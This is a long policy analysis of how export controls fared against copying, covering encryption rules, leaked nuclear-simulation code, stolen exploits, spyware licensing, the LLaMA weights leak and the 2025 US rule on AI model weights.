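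There is still some evidence that the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. PGP was available abroad from 1991, but American companies couldn't freely export strong encryption in ordinary retail products until 2000. Reinhold complains that the restrictions discouraged companies from building encryption into operating systems and computer chips. He says this made everyone less secure, which it did, but it was also what the NSA wanted. The 1996 government study also found that the controls may have kept American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software.

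Buyers with money and a clear need didn't have to wait for stronger encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported Netscape and Microsoft browsers. According to a 1998 report by a US government advisory committee, Brokat had half the European market for internet banking. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, but had led to the rest. The delay therefore mainly affected ordinary users, and the controls gave foreign competitors an opening in a growing market.

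How much of the delay the controls caused is harder to determine. In 2000, Diffie and Landau wrote that the encrypted share of the world's communications was "still minuscule" and blamed technical difficulty and weak demand as well as politics. Adoption remained slow after the controls ended. Apple did not announce default encryption for iPhones until September 2014, and Google soon followed with Android. Encrypted pages did not reach half of all pages loaded in Firefox until around the start of 2017, according to Mozilla's data. If export rules had been the main obstacle, most of this should have happened much sooner.

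Americans could legally use encryption of any strength, but companies often sold them the same weak products as everyone else, so they can't serve as a comparison group for measuring the controls' effect. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in browsers and other mass-market products by several years at most, with cost and indifference explaining much of the remaining delay. Determined users faced almost no delay once PGP was online.

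Copying also seems to have been only one reason the policy ended. By 1999, a bill to free encryption had passed through five committees of the House of Representatives, although some had rewritten it to strengthen the controls. Electronic commerce needed security, and Vice President Al Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. Even the military had a reason to want change, because it hoped to buy ordinary commercial software with good encryption. The NSA accepted the new rules. Copying had made the controls less useful, and they had become much more expensive as the internet grew. The Economic Strategy Institute predicted in 1998 that they would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, but the rules changed before anyone could test the forecast.

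### Weak modes that outlived the rules

Some of the harm came much later. In the mid-1990s, engineers designed the web's main encryption protocol so that an American server could communicate with both domestic and exported browsers. The server and browser agreed on an encryption method when they connected, and the choices included weak "export-grade" modes with 40-bit message keys and 512-bit public keys. Public keys have to be longer than message keys to be equally strong. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit message key with a public key of about 650 bits, so a 512-bit public key was weak even by the standards of the late 1990s.

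Many servers still accepted these modes fifteen years after the rules had made them unnecessary. In March 2015 researchers disclosed the FREAK attack, which Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues describe in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a public Wi-Fi network, could alter a browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a programming error, even though they had not requested it. The attacker could break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Because servers often reused the key, the attacker could then read or change later traffic.

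University of Michigan researchers found that, when the attack became public, about 37 percent of servers with certificates trusted by browsers accepted the weak keys. The share fell quickly as operators changed their settings. Users were exposed only if their browsers also had the error, as Apple's Safari and the standard browser on many Android phones did.

Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself and a different export-grade mode. Most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. The method would have worked against roughly 7 percent of the million most popular websites with encrypted connections.

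The United States, the exporting country, was exposed too. Software developers had kept copying the weak modes into new versions long after anyone needed them, and American servers accepted them like any others. A government can repeal a rule that requires weakened software, but it has no practical way to find and remove every copy of the weakness.

### Files for making guns

The government faced a similar problem with physical weapons in 2013. Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether it needed a license. By then, users had reportedly downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

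Defense Distributed removed the files and sued in 2015. It argued, as Bernstein had, that requiring a license to publish them violated the First Amendment. The Fifth Circuit appeals court refused in 2016 to let it publish the files while the case continued. The judges reasoned that a delay would harm the group only temporarily, while files posted online would stay there even if the government eventually won. They did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the files.

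The government changed its position in 2018 and agreed to a settlement that allowed publication. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement within days of the files going online. Wilson then began selling the files to customers in the United States, which the export rules allowed. In 2020 the government moved many firearms to the Commerce Department's list but kept a license requirement for posting files ready for use in making a gun's frame or receiver, even if copies are already public. After more litigation, that requirement took effect in 2021.

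The rule can stop an American company from running an open website for such files, which probably makes them somewhat harder for a casual user to find. It has little effect on someone who is willing to search. Making a gun from a file still requires a printer, materials and some skill, so downloads overstate the number of working guns. New designs also didn't depend on Americans. In 2020 a developer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun designed for people in countries where they can't easily buy regulated gun parts.

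## Copies entrusted to approved holders

Some owners give software only to people they have vetted, under licenses that forbid passing it on. Nuclear simulation codes, hacking tools made for intelligence agencies, police spyware and an early AI model from Meta all reached their users this way. In each case, people outside the approved group got at least part of the software, but how long this took and how valuable that part was varied widely.

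### A nuclear code with thousands of users

MCNP is a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. It calculates how neutrons and other particles move through matter. It simulates millions of particles one at a time and randomly determines, with realistic odds, whether each one changes direction, stops or splits an atom. Engineers use it to design reactors and plan radiation shielding for hospitals. A weapons designer can also use it to calculate how much uranium or plutonium will sustain a chain reaction.

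Los Alamos leaves distribution of MCNP to the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The Energy Department controls exports of the code under its own regulation, 10 CFR Part 810, which lists generally authorized countries that can receive most civilian nuclear technology without a special decision. RSICC needs a specific authorization before it can send the code to other countries or their citizens.

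A country needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States to join the Department of Energy's list of generally authorized destinations. China and Russia have agreements but are not on the list, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 'Generally Authorized' Destination List* (2026). Thailand's agreement took effect in July 2025, and the department added the country in May 2026 after finding no policy or security objection. The list extends well beyond close allies, and in January 2025 it included Egypt, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, according to FindLaw's *Generally Authorized Destinations*.

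Under eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities*, a citizen of an unlisted country who works at a licensed American nuclear facility may receive technology there after signing a confidentiality agreement and getting clearance to move around the site unescorted. The employer must also report the access to the Department of Energy.

*Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (Valentine, 2023) describes fairly thorough checks on individuals. Applicants tell RSICC their employer, citizenships, residency status and the calculations they plan to run. They also give an email address at their organization, because RSICC rejects Gmail and similar accounts. RSICC checks organizations against the government's lists of denied parties and reviews the intended use, since American rules forbid some uses even inside the United States.

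An MCNP license covers one named person in one job, for one purpose. Anyone who changes employers is supposed to dispose of the software and register again. If a university installs MCNP on a shared computer, its system administrators need licenses too, because they could open the files. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* says US citizens may request the source code, and advises most other applicants to request only the compiled program if they want to avoid delays.

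After delivery, the controls rely mainly on the user. Purdue University's *RSICC License Request* tells users to keep the disks safe, not to share them and to return them when they no longer need access. The return requirement would reveal a missing disk, but not whether someone had copied it. RSICC's records are more useful for finding out who had legitimate access. Valentine reports that the Energy Department's inspector general, the FBI and the US Attorney's Office have used them in investigations.

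A leak is hard to avoid when many people hold copies. RSICC has distributed more than 23,000 copies of MCNP since 2010, over 27 percent of them to foreign organizations, according to *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024). Some users received several versions, so there are fewer holders than copies. But if there were 5,000 holders, and each had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the code in a given year, the leak formula would put the chance of at least one leak that year above 99 percent.

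### MCNP in Iran

Iran is the clearest test of whether MCNP stays with approved users. RSICC's 2016 *Software Export Control Agreement* prohibits distribution to any company or citizen of Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Iranian scientists use MCNP anyway and name it in their papers.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of concrete and metal shields in photoneutron reduction*, Jahanimehr and Abtahi (2025) used a version of MCNP called MCNPX to compare concrete walls for a hospital radiotherapy room. Both work at a university in Qazvin, Iran, and their simulations took about two months on a 64-core computer. Isazadeh and Abdi Saray (2024), at Urmia University, used MCNPX to test a type of glass as an X-ray shield in *A comparative Monte Carlo simulation study on shielding features*. Iranian use probably goes back much further, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Iranian Dual-Use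 Nuclear Technology* lists a 2002 paper that compared a new method with results from MCNP-4B.

These papers are good evidence that the code was used but weak evidence that it leaked. A scientist might have brought a copy home from a foreign university or received one from a colleague, and some of the work may have been legal. For *Comparison of TG‐43 dosimetric parameters of brachytherapy sources* (2016), Zaker, Zehtabian and colleagues used three versions of the code. The team included researchers in Las Vegas as well as Shiraz, so an American co-author could have had a license.

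It is also unclear how much the controls delayed Iranian users. The Qazvin and Urmia papers both used version 2.6, which RSICC dates to April 2008. The researchers may have been unable to get a newer version, or they may have kept the old one because it worked. A program from 2008 is still usable for radiation shielding, since the physics hasn't changed.

The more serious concern is weapons work. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, selected 157 Iranian papers on technology relevant to nuclear weapons and found that MCNP and related codes were the most common for neutron calculations. One paper reports calculations of the critical mass of uranium spheres at enrichment levels from 15 to 96 percent, surrounded by different neutron-reflecting materials. Weapons designers use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and beryllium, one of the reflectors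 in the paper, has a known use in weapons.

Gorwitz and his co-authors infer from this and from Iran's past weapons program that civilian research is covering for weapons development. The inference is plausible, but the papers alone can't establish it. They chose the papers for their possible relevance to weapons, so the sample doesn't show what most Iranian users do with MCNP. Albright himself told VOA (2024) that it was "not obvious" from the documents that the researchers were working on weapons codes.

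MCNP would save a weapons program time, but the program would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, and other software to simulate the explosives that compress it. For civilian work, Iranian scientists can legally use Geant4 instead, a free toolkit developed by an international collaboration based at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Isazadeh and Abdi Saray ran their study in both programs, and the results for one glass sample at 40 kiloelectronvolts differed by about 5 percent.

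Part 810 has therefore failed to keep the code from Iran, although it may have blocked access to newer versions and official support. Valentine says that RSICC has distributed over 150,000 packages "without issue". Some copies that left Oak Ridge are likely now in Iran, so that description can apply, at most, to the center's own procedures.

### An insider at Trenchant

A much smaller group had access to the hacking tools made by Trenchant, a division of the American defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant's engineers look for flaws in phones, browsers and other software, then write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to break in. The most valuable exploits are zero-days, which rely on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

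Trenchant's general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen Trade Secrets to Russian Broker*, over three years he took at least eight exploit components that the company was supposed to sell only to the US government and select allies. He sold them to a broker that advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO.

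Williams was about as well vetted as anyone could be. Uren reports that Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the companies that became Trenchant. His position also gave him privileged access to Trenchant's network. The tools would have reached Russia even if the customers had guarded their copies perfectly, so any count of the people who might leak a program has to include those who make it.

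Each count against Williams carried a maximum of ten years in prison, according to TechNadu's *L3Harris Trenchant Former Executive Pleads Guilty to Selling Zero-Day Exploits*. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to a little over seven years. The broker had promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, which for three years evidently outweighed the threat of prison.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Defense Contractor Boss Pleads Guilty to Selling Zero-Day Exploits to Russia* reports that the broker also agreed to pay for support after the sale. An exploit often has to fit a particular version of a phone or browser, and someone has to adjust it when that version changes. The payments suggest that the broker or its customers couldn't easily do all the work themselves.

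Williams still saved them a great deal of time, since the RAND study suggested that outsiders rarely find the same flaw within a year. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) values the stolen trade secrets at $35 million.

When the Treasury Department sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, it said the broker had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorized user, whom it did not name. The following month, Google's security researchers described Coruna, a kit of iPhone exploits that a suspected Russian espionage group had used against Ukrainians and that later reached criminals in China. Former employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit. Williams's theft is an obvious possible route, but neither account proved that the kit came from him.

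Unlike RSICC, the owner of a stolen exploit can respond by reporting the flaw to Apple or Google, and the resulting update will disable the stolen copy on every device that installs it. The update also disables the owner's copy, so an owner will report the flaw only with good reason to suspect a theft.

### Spyware under country-by-country licenses

Companies that sell spyware to police and intelligence agencies also depend on exploits, but they have more customers, and governments license their exports country by country. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group that had earlier set the 64-bit limit for encryption, added a control on "intrusion software". Its members defined this as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections to take or change data, or to make the device run outside instructions.

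The export control covers the systems that create, deliver and operate spyware, but not the spyware itself. An infected phone carries a copy wherever its owner goes, so controlling the spyware could have turned victims into unlicensed exporters.

Wassenaar members also placed export controls on technology for developing intrusion software. This alarmed security researchers, who regularly send working exploits to companies in other countries so that the companies can fix the flaws. When BIS proposed an American version of the control in May 2015, researchers and technology companies objected so strongly that the government shelved it. Wassenaar members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks in December 2017. The American rule took effect in March 2022.

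That rule came with a license exception for cybersecurity exports, which covers most of the world but not the countries under the strictest American embargoes. Exporters usually still need a license for government customers in Group D countries, which include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. For China, Russia and some others, they usually need one for private customers too, unless they are reporting a security flaw or helping respond to an attack. The exception also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into a system without permission. Governments face stricter rules than companies because they are the main customers for spyware. The rules for some encryption in 2000 were also stricter for governments.

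In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, a company in Milan, including source code and records of sales to Sudan and Ethiopia. The files also included an exploit for an unpatched flaw in Adobe Flash, which was then common on personal computers. Criminals added the exploit to their own hacking kits within days.

Other groups used the leak much later. The security company F-Secure reported in 2017 that hackers it called the Callisto Group had used Hacking Team's spyware against officials and journalists in Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus. The hackers seemed to have used ready-made installers from the leak without rewriting the source code. In 2020 Kaspersky, another security company, described attacks on diplomats and aid organizations with a modified version of a Hacking Team tool that stays on a computer even after its hard drive is replaced.

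Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export license in spring 2016, so the company needed separate approval for each customer outside the European Union. The change could not affect the spyware that had already leaked online. It could still limit access to what the leak didn't provide, including new exploits and help for customers when old exploits stopped working. Losing the license did not end the business. The company later changed owners and became Memento Labs, and in 2025 Kaspersky linked new spyware to it.

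In November 2021, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel's defense ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy Israeli hacking tools from 102 to 37. The countries removed included Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Earlier that month, the United States had added two Israeli spyware companies, NSO Group and Candiru, to the Entity List.

Several smaller Israeli companies closed over the next two years, and NSO cut about 100 jobs in 2022. Licensing probably contributed, since the countries Israel removed from its list included some of the industry's best customers. But NSO also faced the American restrictions, lawsuits from WhatsApp and Apple, and heavy debts. It's hard to say how much of the damage came from the shorter list alone.

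Some vendors operated from countries with easier rules. Intellexa, founded by a former Israeli intelligence officer, sold its Predator spyware through companies in Greece and elsewhere in Europe. In 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had approved an export to Madagascar. But Intellexa was already working in Europe before Israel shortened its list, so the cut can't explain why it operated there.

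Moving also doesn't protect a company from a government that enforces its rules. In 2020, German authorities raided FinFisher, a spyware company in Munich, and it filed for insolvency in early 2022. In 2023, prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without an export license.

Licensing seems to hurt individual vendors more than it reduces the supply of spyware. When a country shortens its list of approved buyers, its companies lose customers, but engineers who know how to find flaws can take jobs elsewhere. The controls are still stronger than the leak of Hacking Team's code might suggest, because spyware customers who want tools that work on this year's phones depend on a company that a government can license, search or prosecute.

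### A week for Meta's model

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on February 24, 2023. The company offered the model weights for noncommercial research and decided on requests case by case. Researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry could apply. Approved researchers received a complete set of files that they could run and modify on their own.

On March 3 someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights of Meta's models. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but users could keep sharing them directly with one another. Within a week, a programmer released software that ran the smallest model on an ordinary MacBook.

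To be approved, recipients only had to identify themselves and accept the license. Meta did not require the protected computers that a defense contractor would use. Leaking the files carried no special penalty comparable to Williams's prison term, and the leaker was never publicly named. Meta said in July that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, so anyone willing to share a copy had a large audience.

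The leak let the excluded parties study and adapt the model without Meta's approval, though it did not give them Meta's training methods or computers. Training the largest LLaMA model had taken about three weeks on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, so the leak saved its recipients time and a large expense.

After the leak, Meta opened access further, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a license that allowed commercial use. Users still had to request the files and accept conditions, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, but Meta no longer judged the merits of each research project. Later Llama releases followed the same general approach. The leak may have influenced this, though Meta also had commercial reasons to want many developers using its models.

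### Why some copies stayed in longer

| Software | Who could hold it | Time before it escaped | What outsiders gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCNP | Thousands of named users | Unknown, but probably in use in Iran by 2002 | Working versions, some of them old |
| Trenchant's exploits | The US government and select allies | Unknown for each tool; thefts continued for three years | At least eight components and some support |
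| Hacking Team's spyware | Dozens of government customers | More than a decade after the company began | The code and tools as of July 2015, without updates |
| LLaMA | Approved researchers | One week | The complete weights |

The number of holders explains only part of the difference. MCNP has had far more users than Trenchant has customers, yet nuclear engineers had little reason to post their copies online. Each copy is tied to a named person who may need RSICC's approval again for the next version. An anonymous researcher who posted LLaMA had much less to lose and a far larger audience.

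Secrecy mattered most for Trenchant. An exploit loses its value when the software's maker learns about the flaw, so everyone who has one, including a thief, wants to keep it secret. This can limit a leak to a few buyers for years, but they may be the ones a government most wanted to exclude. By contrast, after Hacking Team's Flash exploit became public, it spread widely among criminals within days, but Adobe released a fix the same week.

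A shortage of experts offered some protection with exploits and spyware, because customers kept needing experts to repair or replace the tools. It offered much less with LLaMA, since thousands of programmers already knew how to run a language model and could use one another's improvements. MCNP takes training to use well, but physics students around the world learn similar methods. Enriched uranium was a much bigger obstacle for Iran's weapons program than the software was.

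## Model weights under country tiers: the US rule of January 2025

Meta decided for itself who could have LLaMA, because American export rules had no entry for model weights at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the first one in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, but exempted some recipients based on where they were headquartered. It also set country quotas for AI chips. BIS never enforced the rule and repealed most of it in November 2026.

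### Which models needed a license

The new Commerce Control List entry, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of an AI model, meaning any values the model learned in training. It applied only if the training took at least 10^26 operations and the developer had not published the weights. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. The total included operations used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model, but not those used for collecting and preparing the training data.

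A leading AI chip in 2024 performed roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 30,000 chips would take a little over three months.

The E in 4E091 classifies model weights as technology rather than software. The deemed export rule therefore covered them, though it would not have covered a compiled program. Without an exemption, a lab would have needed permission before a Chinese or Indian researcher on its staff could work with the weights. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries.

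The control did not apply to open-weight models, however large, because their weights counted as "published" under the same definition that would exempt the Houston company's pump program. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption did not yet affect any model that the threshold would have covered.

A second exemption allowed the threshold to rise. BIS explained that it did not want to control closed models less powerful than the best open one, because nobody would want to steal them. But the entry compared training operations rather than the models themselves. Suppose it takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by a range of common benchmarks. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no license, even if efficient training had made it better than the open model, while one trained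 with 4 × 10^26 would need a license even if it was worse. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, and the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to provide technical opinions.

Companies often download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. These private versions stayed exempt if the added training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching the best open model takes 6 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of that is 1.5 × 10^25, so the limit is 2 × 10^25. A company that trains this model further is exempt if it adds 10^25 operations, but needs a license to send its version abroad if it adds 5 × 10^25. The larger addition exceeds the limit and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is also above the main threshold.

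### Who could receive a copy

The rule sorted countries into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said it chose these partners because their governments take steps to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. The third group was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. All other countries were in the second group, including India, Israel and 17 members of the European Union, among them Poland.

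A new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let exporters send controlled weights to a company if both it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in the first group of countries. The company could keep the weights anywhere except Macau or a D:5 country, provided the building and computers holding them met certain security conditions.

Anyone else needed an individual license, and BIS gave two accounts of how it would decide. On one page of its explanation, it said it would presume denial for "every license application" involving controlled weights. On the next, it said it would presume denial for destinations outside the first group and approval for those inside it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* repeats the second version. An applicant can try to overcome a presumption of denial, but few companies would plan a business around doing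 so.

The regulation's text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets a presumption of denial for end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are outside the first group. It states no presumption for anyone else. The presumption of denial therefore depended on the recipient's headquarters, not on the destination. The presumption of approval appears only in BIS's introduction, which carries less legal weight than the regulation. It would rarely have mattered, because most companies that qualified for it could use the exception instead of applying for a license.

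### Three data centers

Suppose an American lab has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no open model comes close. The lab wants to keep copies abroad so that customers there get faster answers.

The first data center is in Tokyo and belongs to a Japanese company, so the lab can use the exception instead of applying for a license. It has to make sure the data center meets the security conditions, but the rule doesn't limit how many such copies the lab can place with Japanese companies.

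The second data center is in Mumbai and belongs to an Indian company. The exception doesn't apply, so BIS would review a license application with a presumption of denial. Excellent security might help the application but wouldn't remove the presumption. Moving the copy to the Indian company's building in Tokyo wouldn't remove it either. If an American cloud company owned the data center in Mumbai, the lab could send the weights there under the exception.

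The third is in Malaysia and belongs to a Chinese company. BIS presumes denial, as it does for the Indian company. The regulation treated India and China differently only as locations. An American company could keep the weights in India under the exception, but not in China.

| Headquarters of the company receiving the weights | Data center in Japan | Data center in India | Data center in China |
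|---|---|---|---|
| United States or a partner country | Exception, with security conditions | Exception, with security conditions | License needed; no presumption in the regulation, denial according to BIS's explanation |
| India | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

A middle-group government could escape the policy on weights only by joining the first group. If it gave the US government assurances about protecting chips, BIS could raise its chip quota by up to 100 percent, but the policy on weights stayed the same. An Indian company could earn approved status for large chip purchases and still not be allowed to keep controlled weights in a data center it owned and ran. It could use a model with controlled weights over a network, because the rule put no new restrictions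 on hosted access.

### Guarding the copy

Most of the security conditions came from existing US government standards. Data centers had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the government's strictest standard for unclassified information held by cloud companies. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, or an alarm system had to bring a response within 15 minutes.

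Other conditions dealt with copying directly. The weights had to sit on devices that no other organization used. The operator had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, and block anything faster. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers. One terabyte of weights can be extracted in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than nearly any home internet connection today.

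The operator also had to vet everyone who could enter the data center without an escort. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, and look more closely at those who had worked for companies headquartered there. It also needed a program for detecting insider threats. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's hacking tools to a Russian broker, would have passed the employment check because his intelligence career was in Australia, but the insider-threat program might have had a better chance of catching him.

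These conditions were due to take effect in January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule. They applied to copies stored abroad. The rule set no security requirements for a lab that kept its weights in the United States, unless the lab had applied for approved status to buy chips for its foreign data centers.

### Weights trained in other countries

Companies could easily have avoided a control on exports from the United States by training their models elsewhere. BIS therefore extended the rule to closed models above the threshold if anyone trained them abroad on chips subject to the EAR. It used a foreign-direct-product rule, which applies American export law to foreign goods made with controlled American technology or equipment. This one treated the data center as the factory, the chips as its major components and the weights as the product.

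If a French company trained such a model in Lyon on Nvidia chips, it could send the weights to a German company under the exception. To send them to a Brazilian bank, it would need an American license, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Compressing the model or training it further on other chips would not remove this requirement. But if the French company published the weights, the bank could download them and no one would need a license.

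Enforcing this would have been difficult. A Chinese company could rent American chips in Malaysia, train a model there and send the weights home over the internet. BIS tried to learn of such cases through cloud providers. It warned them in the regulation that helping a customer headquartered outside the first group to train a controlled model created a "substantial risk" of an illegal export. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the model abroad, and they might also be held responsible if the customer did so without a license. This depended on customers answering honestly, and it didn't cover companies that trained models on their own chips.

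### What BIS hoped to achieve

Much of BIS's reasoning was about copying. The designs of AI models and the code to run them are often public or fairly easy to reproduce, but a model without trained weights produces nonsense, so BIS saw the weights as the part worth controlling. Anyone who has them can also remove the safeguards that keep a chatbot from helping with a chemical weapon, for example. BIS worried that a terrorist group with one stolen copy might have the model's full abilities permanently, and that the copy would be very hard to contain.

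BIS aimed to delay the spread of each new generation of models so that governments and companies had time to understand its risks and prepare. It did not claim that the rule would keep any particular capability away from adversaries permanently. It expected foreign suppliers to keep offering more powerful models and wrote that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective. It set the threshold at 10^26 training operations partly because models below that level were already in use around the world.

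The rule also had an economic aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the world's AI should run "on American rails". American labs needed to keep copies of their model weights abroad to serve foreign customers well, and the exception let them do so in most of the world without giving the weights to local companies. The exception also helped American cloud companies, which could offer customers in Mumbai something their Indian competitors could not.

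### How well the design holds up

The number of training operations measures how much computing went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. BIS called it a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures. It also acknowledged that secret improvements in method let some developers get more from the same number of operations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* assumes that training costs fall fourfold a year. If the computing needed for a given capability falls at the same rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in early 2025 could be matched with about 6 × 10^24 two years later, and a closed model with that capability would no longer need a license.

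Because developers budget the number of operations before training, the threshold still let a company know in advance whether it would need a license, whereas benchmark scores are available only after training and depend on the tests used. A fixed threshold is tolerable if it identifies the newest generation of models and officials revise it often. This one could rise automatically as open models improved, but BIS would have had to write a new rule to lower it.

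The exemption for open weights was a bigger weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares the rule to restricting access to a factory while its blueprints are online. An American lab could legally publish its best model for anyone to download, including in China, but a license application to send the model only to an Indian hospital would probably have been refused. BIS accepted this because it judged that open models did more good than harm for the time being, particularly for small companies and AI safety researchers. Requiring a license to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment, although the encryption cases never settled how far it protects code.

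The labs with the most advanced models had strong commercial reasons not to publish them, so the exemption mattered mainly because of what other developers released. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports two assessments by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 the center found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the best models. In July it judged another, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

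If those estimates are right, a perfectly enforced control on closed weights could have kept a typical new capability from excluded countries for only six to eight months. 4E091 could not have slowed the Chinese releases, since published weights were exempt wherever the developer trained them. A delay of six to eight months could still help defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers have the same tools, but it is much less useful against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

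Countries in the middle group objected to being placed there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), US partners and allies protested, as did the industry. The grouping split the European Union, with ten members in the first group and 17 in the middle, even though goods and companies move freely among them. Most of the anger was probably about chips, which these countries wanted to buy in large numbers, while very few of their companies could have expected an American lab to share its best weights. But for weights, the rule gave an Indian company no advantage over a Chinese one, even though India is friendly to the United States.

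There is also a good argument that BIS should have cared more about how well a company protected its copy than about where the company was headquartered. Suppose labs place copies in 50 data centers abroad, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a leak each year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 64 percent. Excluding half of the data centers because of their owners' nationality would reduce it to about 40 percent. Keeping all 50 but improving security until each has a 0.2 percent chance would reduce it to about 10 percent. The rule required good security from Japanese companies but gave an Indian company with equally good security no right to a copy.

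Where a company is headquartered does matter for one kind of risk. A government can order a company on its territory to hand over a file, and guards and data limits can't prevent that. It can also decline to prosecute someone who stole the file. These are good reasons to refuse a company controlled from Beijing, but weaker reasons to refuse one from Warsaw, which would have faced the same presumption of denial.

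### Withdrawn before it took effect

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, which had divided the technology industry from the start, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. BIS said the rule burdened companies, stifled innovation and harmed relations with countries given "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS promised to replace the rule.

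The formal repeal took another 18 months, during which 4E091 remained in the regulations unenforced. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, deleted the entry, along with several of the license exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some of the 2025 provisions on chips. The new rule mainly controls data centers that provide computing power to Chinese companies. The government had already restricted two advanced models in another way, with a June 2026 letter that ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to them.

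According to the 2026 rule, its predecessor "has never been enforced", as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so there is no record of refused licenses, failed inspections or diverted weights by which to judge it. The lack of confirmed weight thefts through December 2025 is not evidence that the earlier rule worked. It did not apply to Chinese open-weight models, so their progress does not show that it failed.

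Even with full enforcement, the rule might have had few measurable effects. BIS believed that developers rarely shared their most advanced weights, so it would have had few applications to refuse. The clearest change would probably have been better security at data centers abroad, which officials could have tracked through the yearly assessments. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because developers already had reason to guard weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

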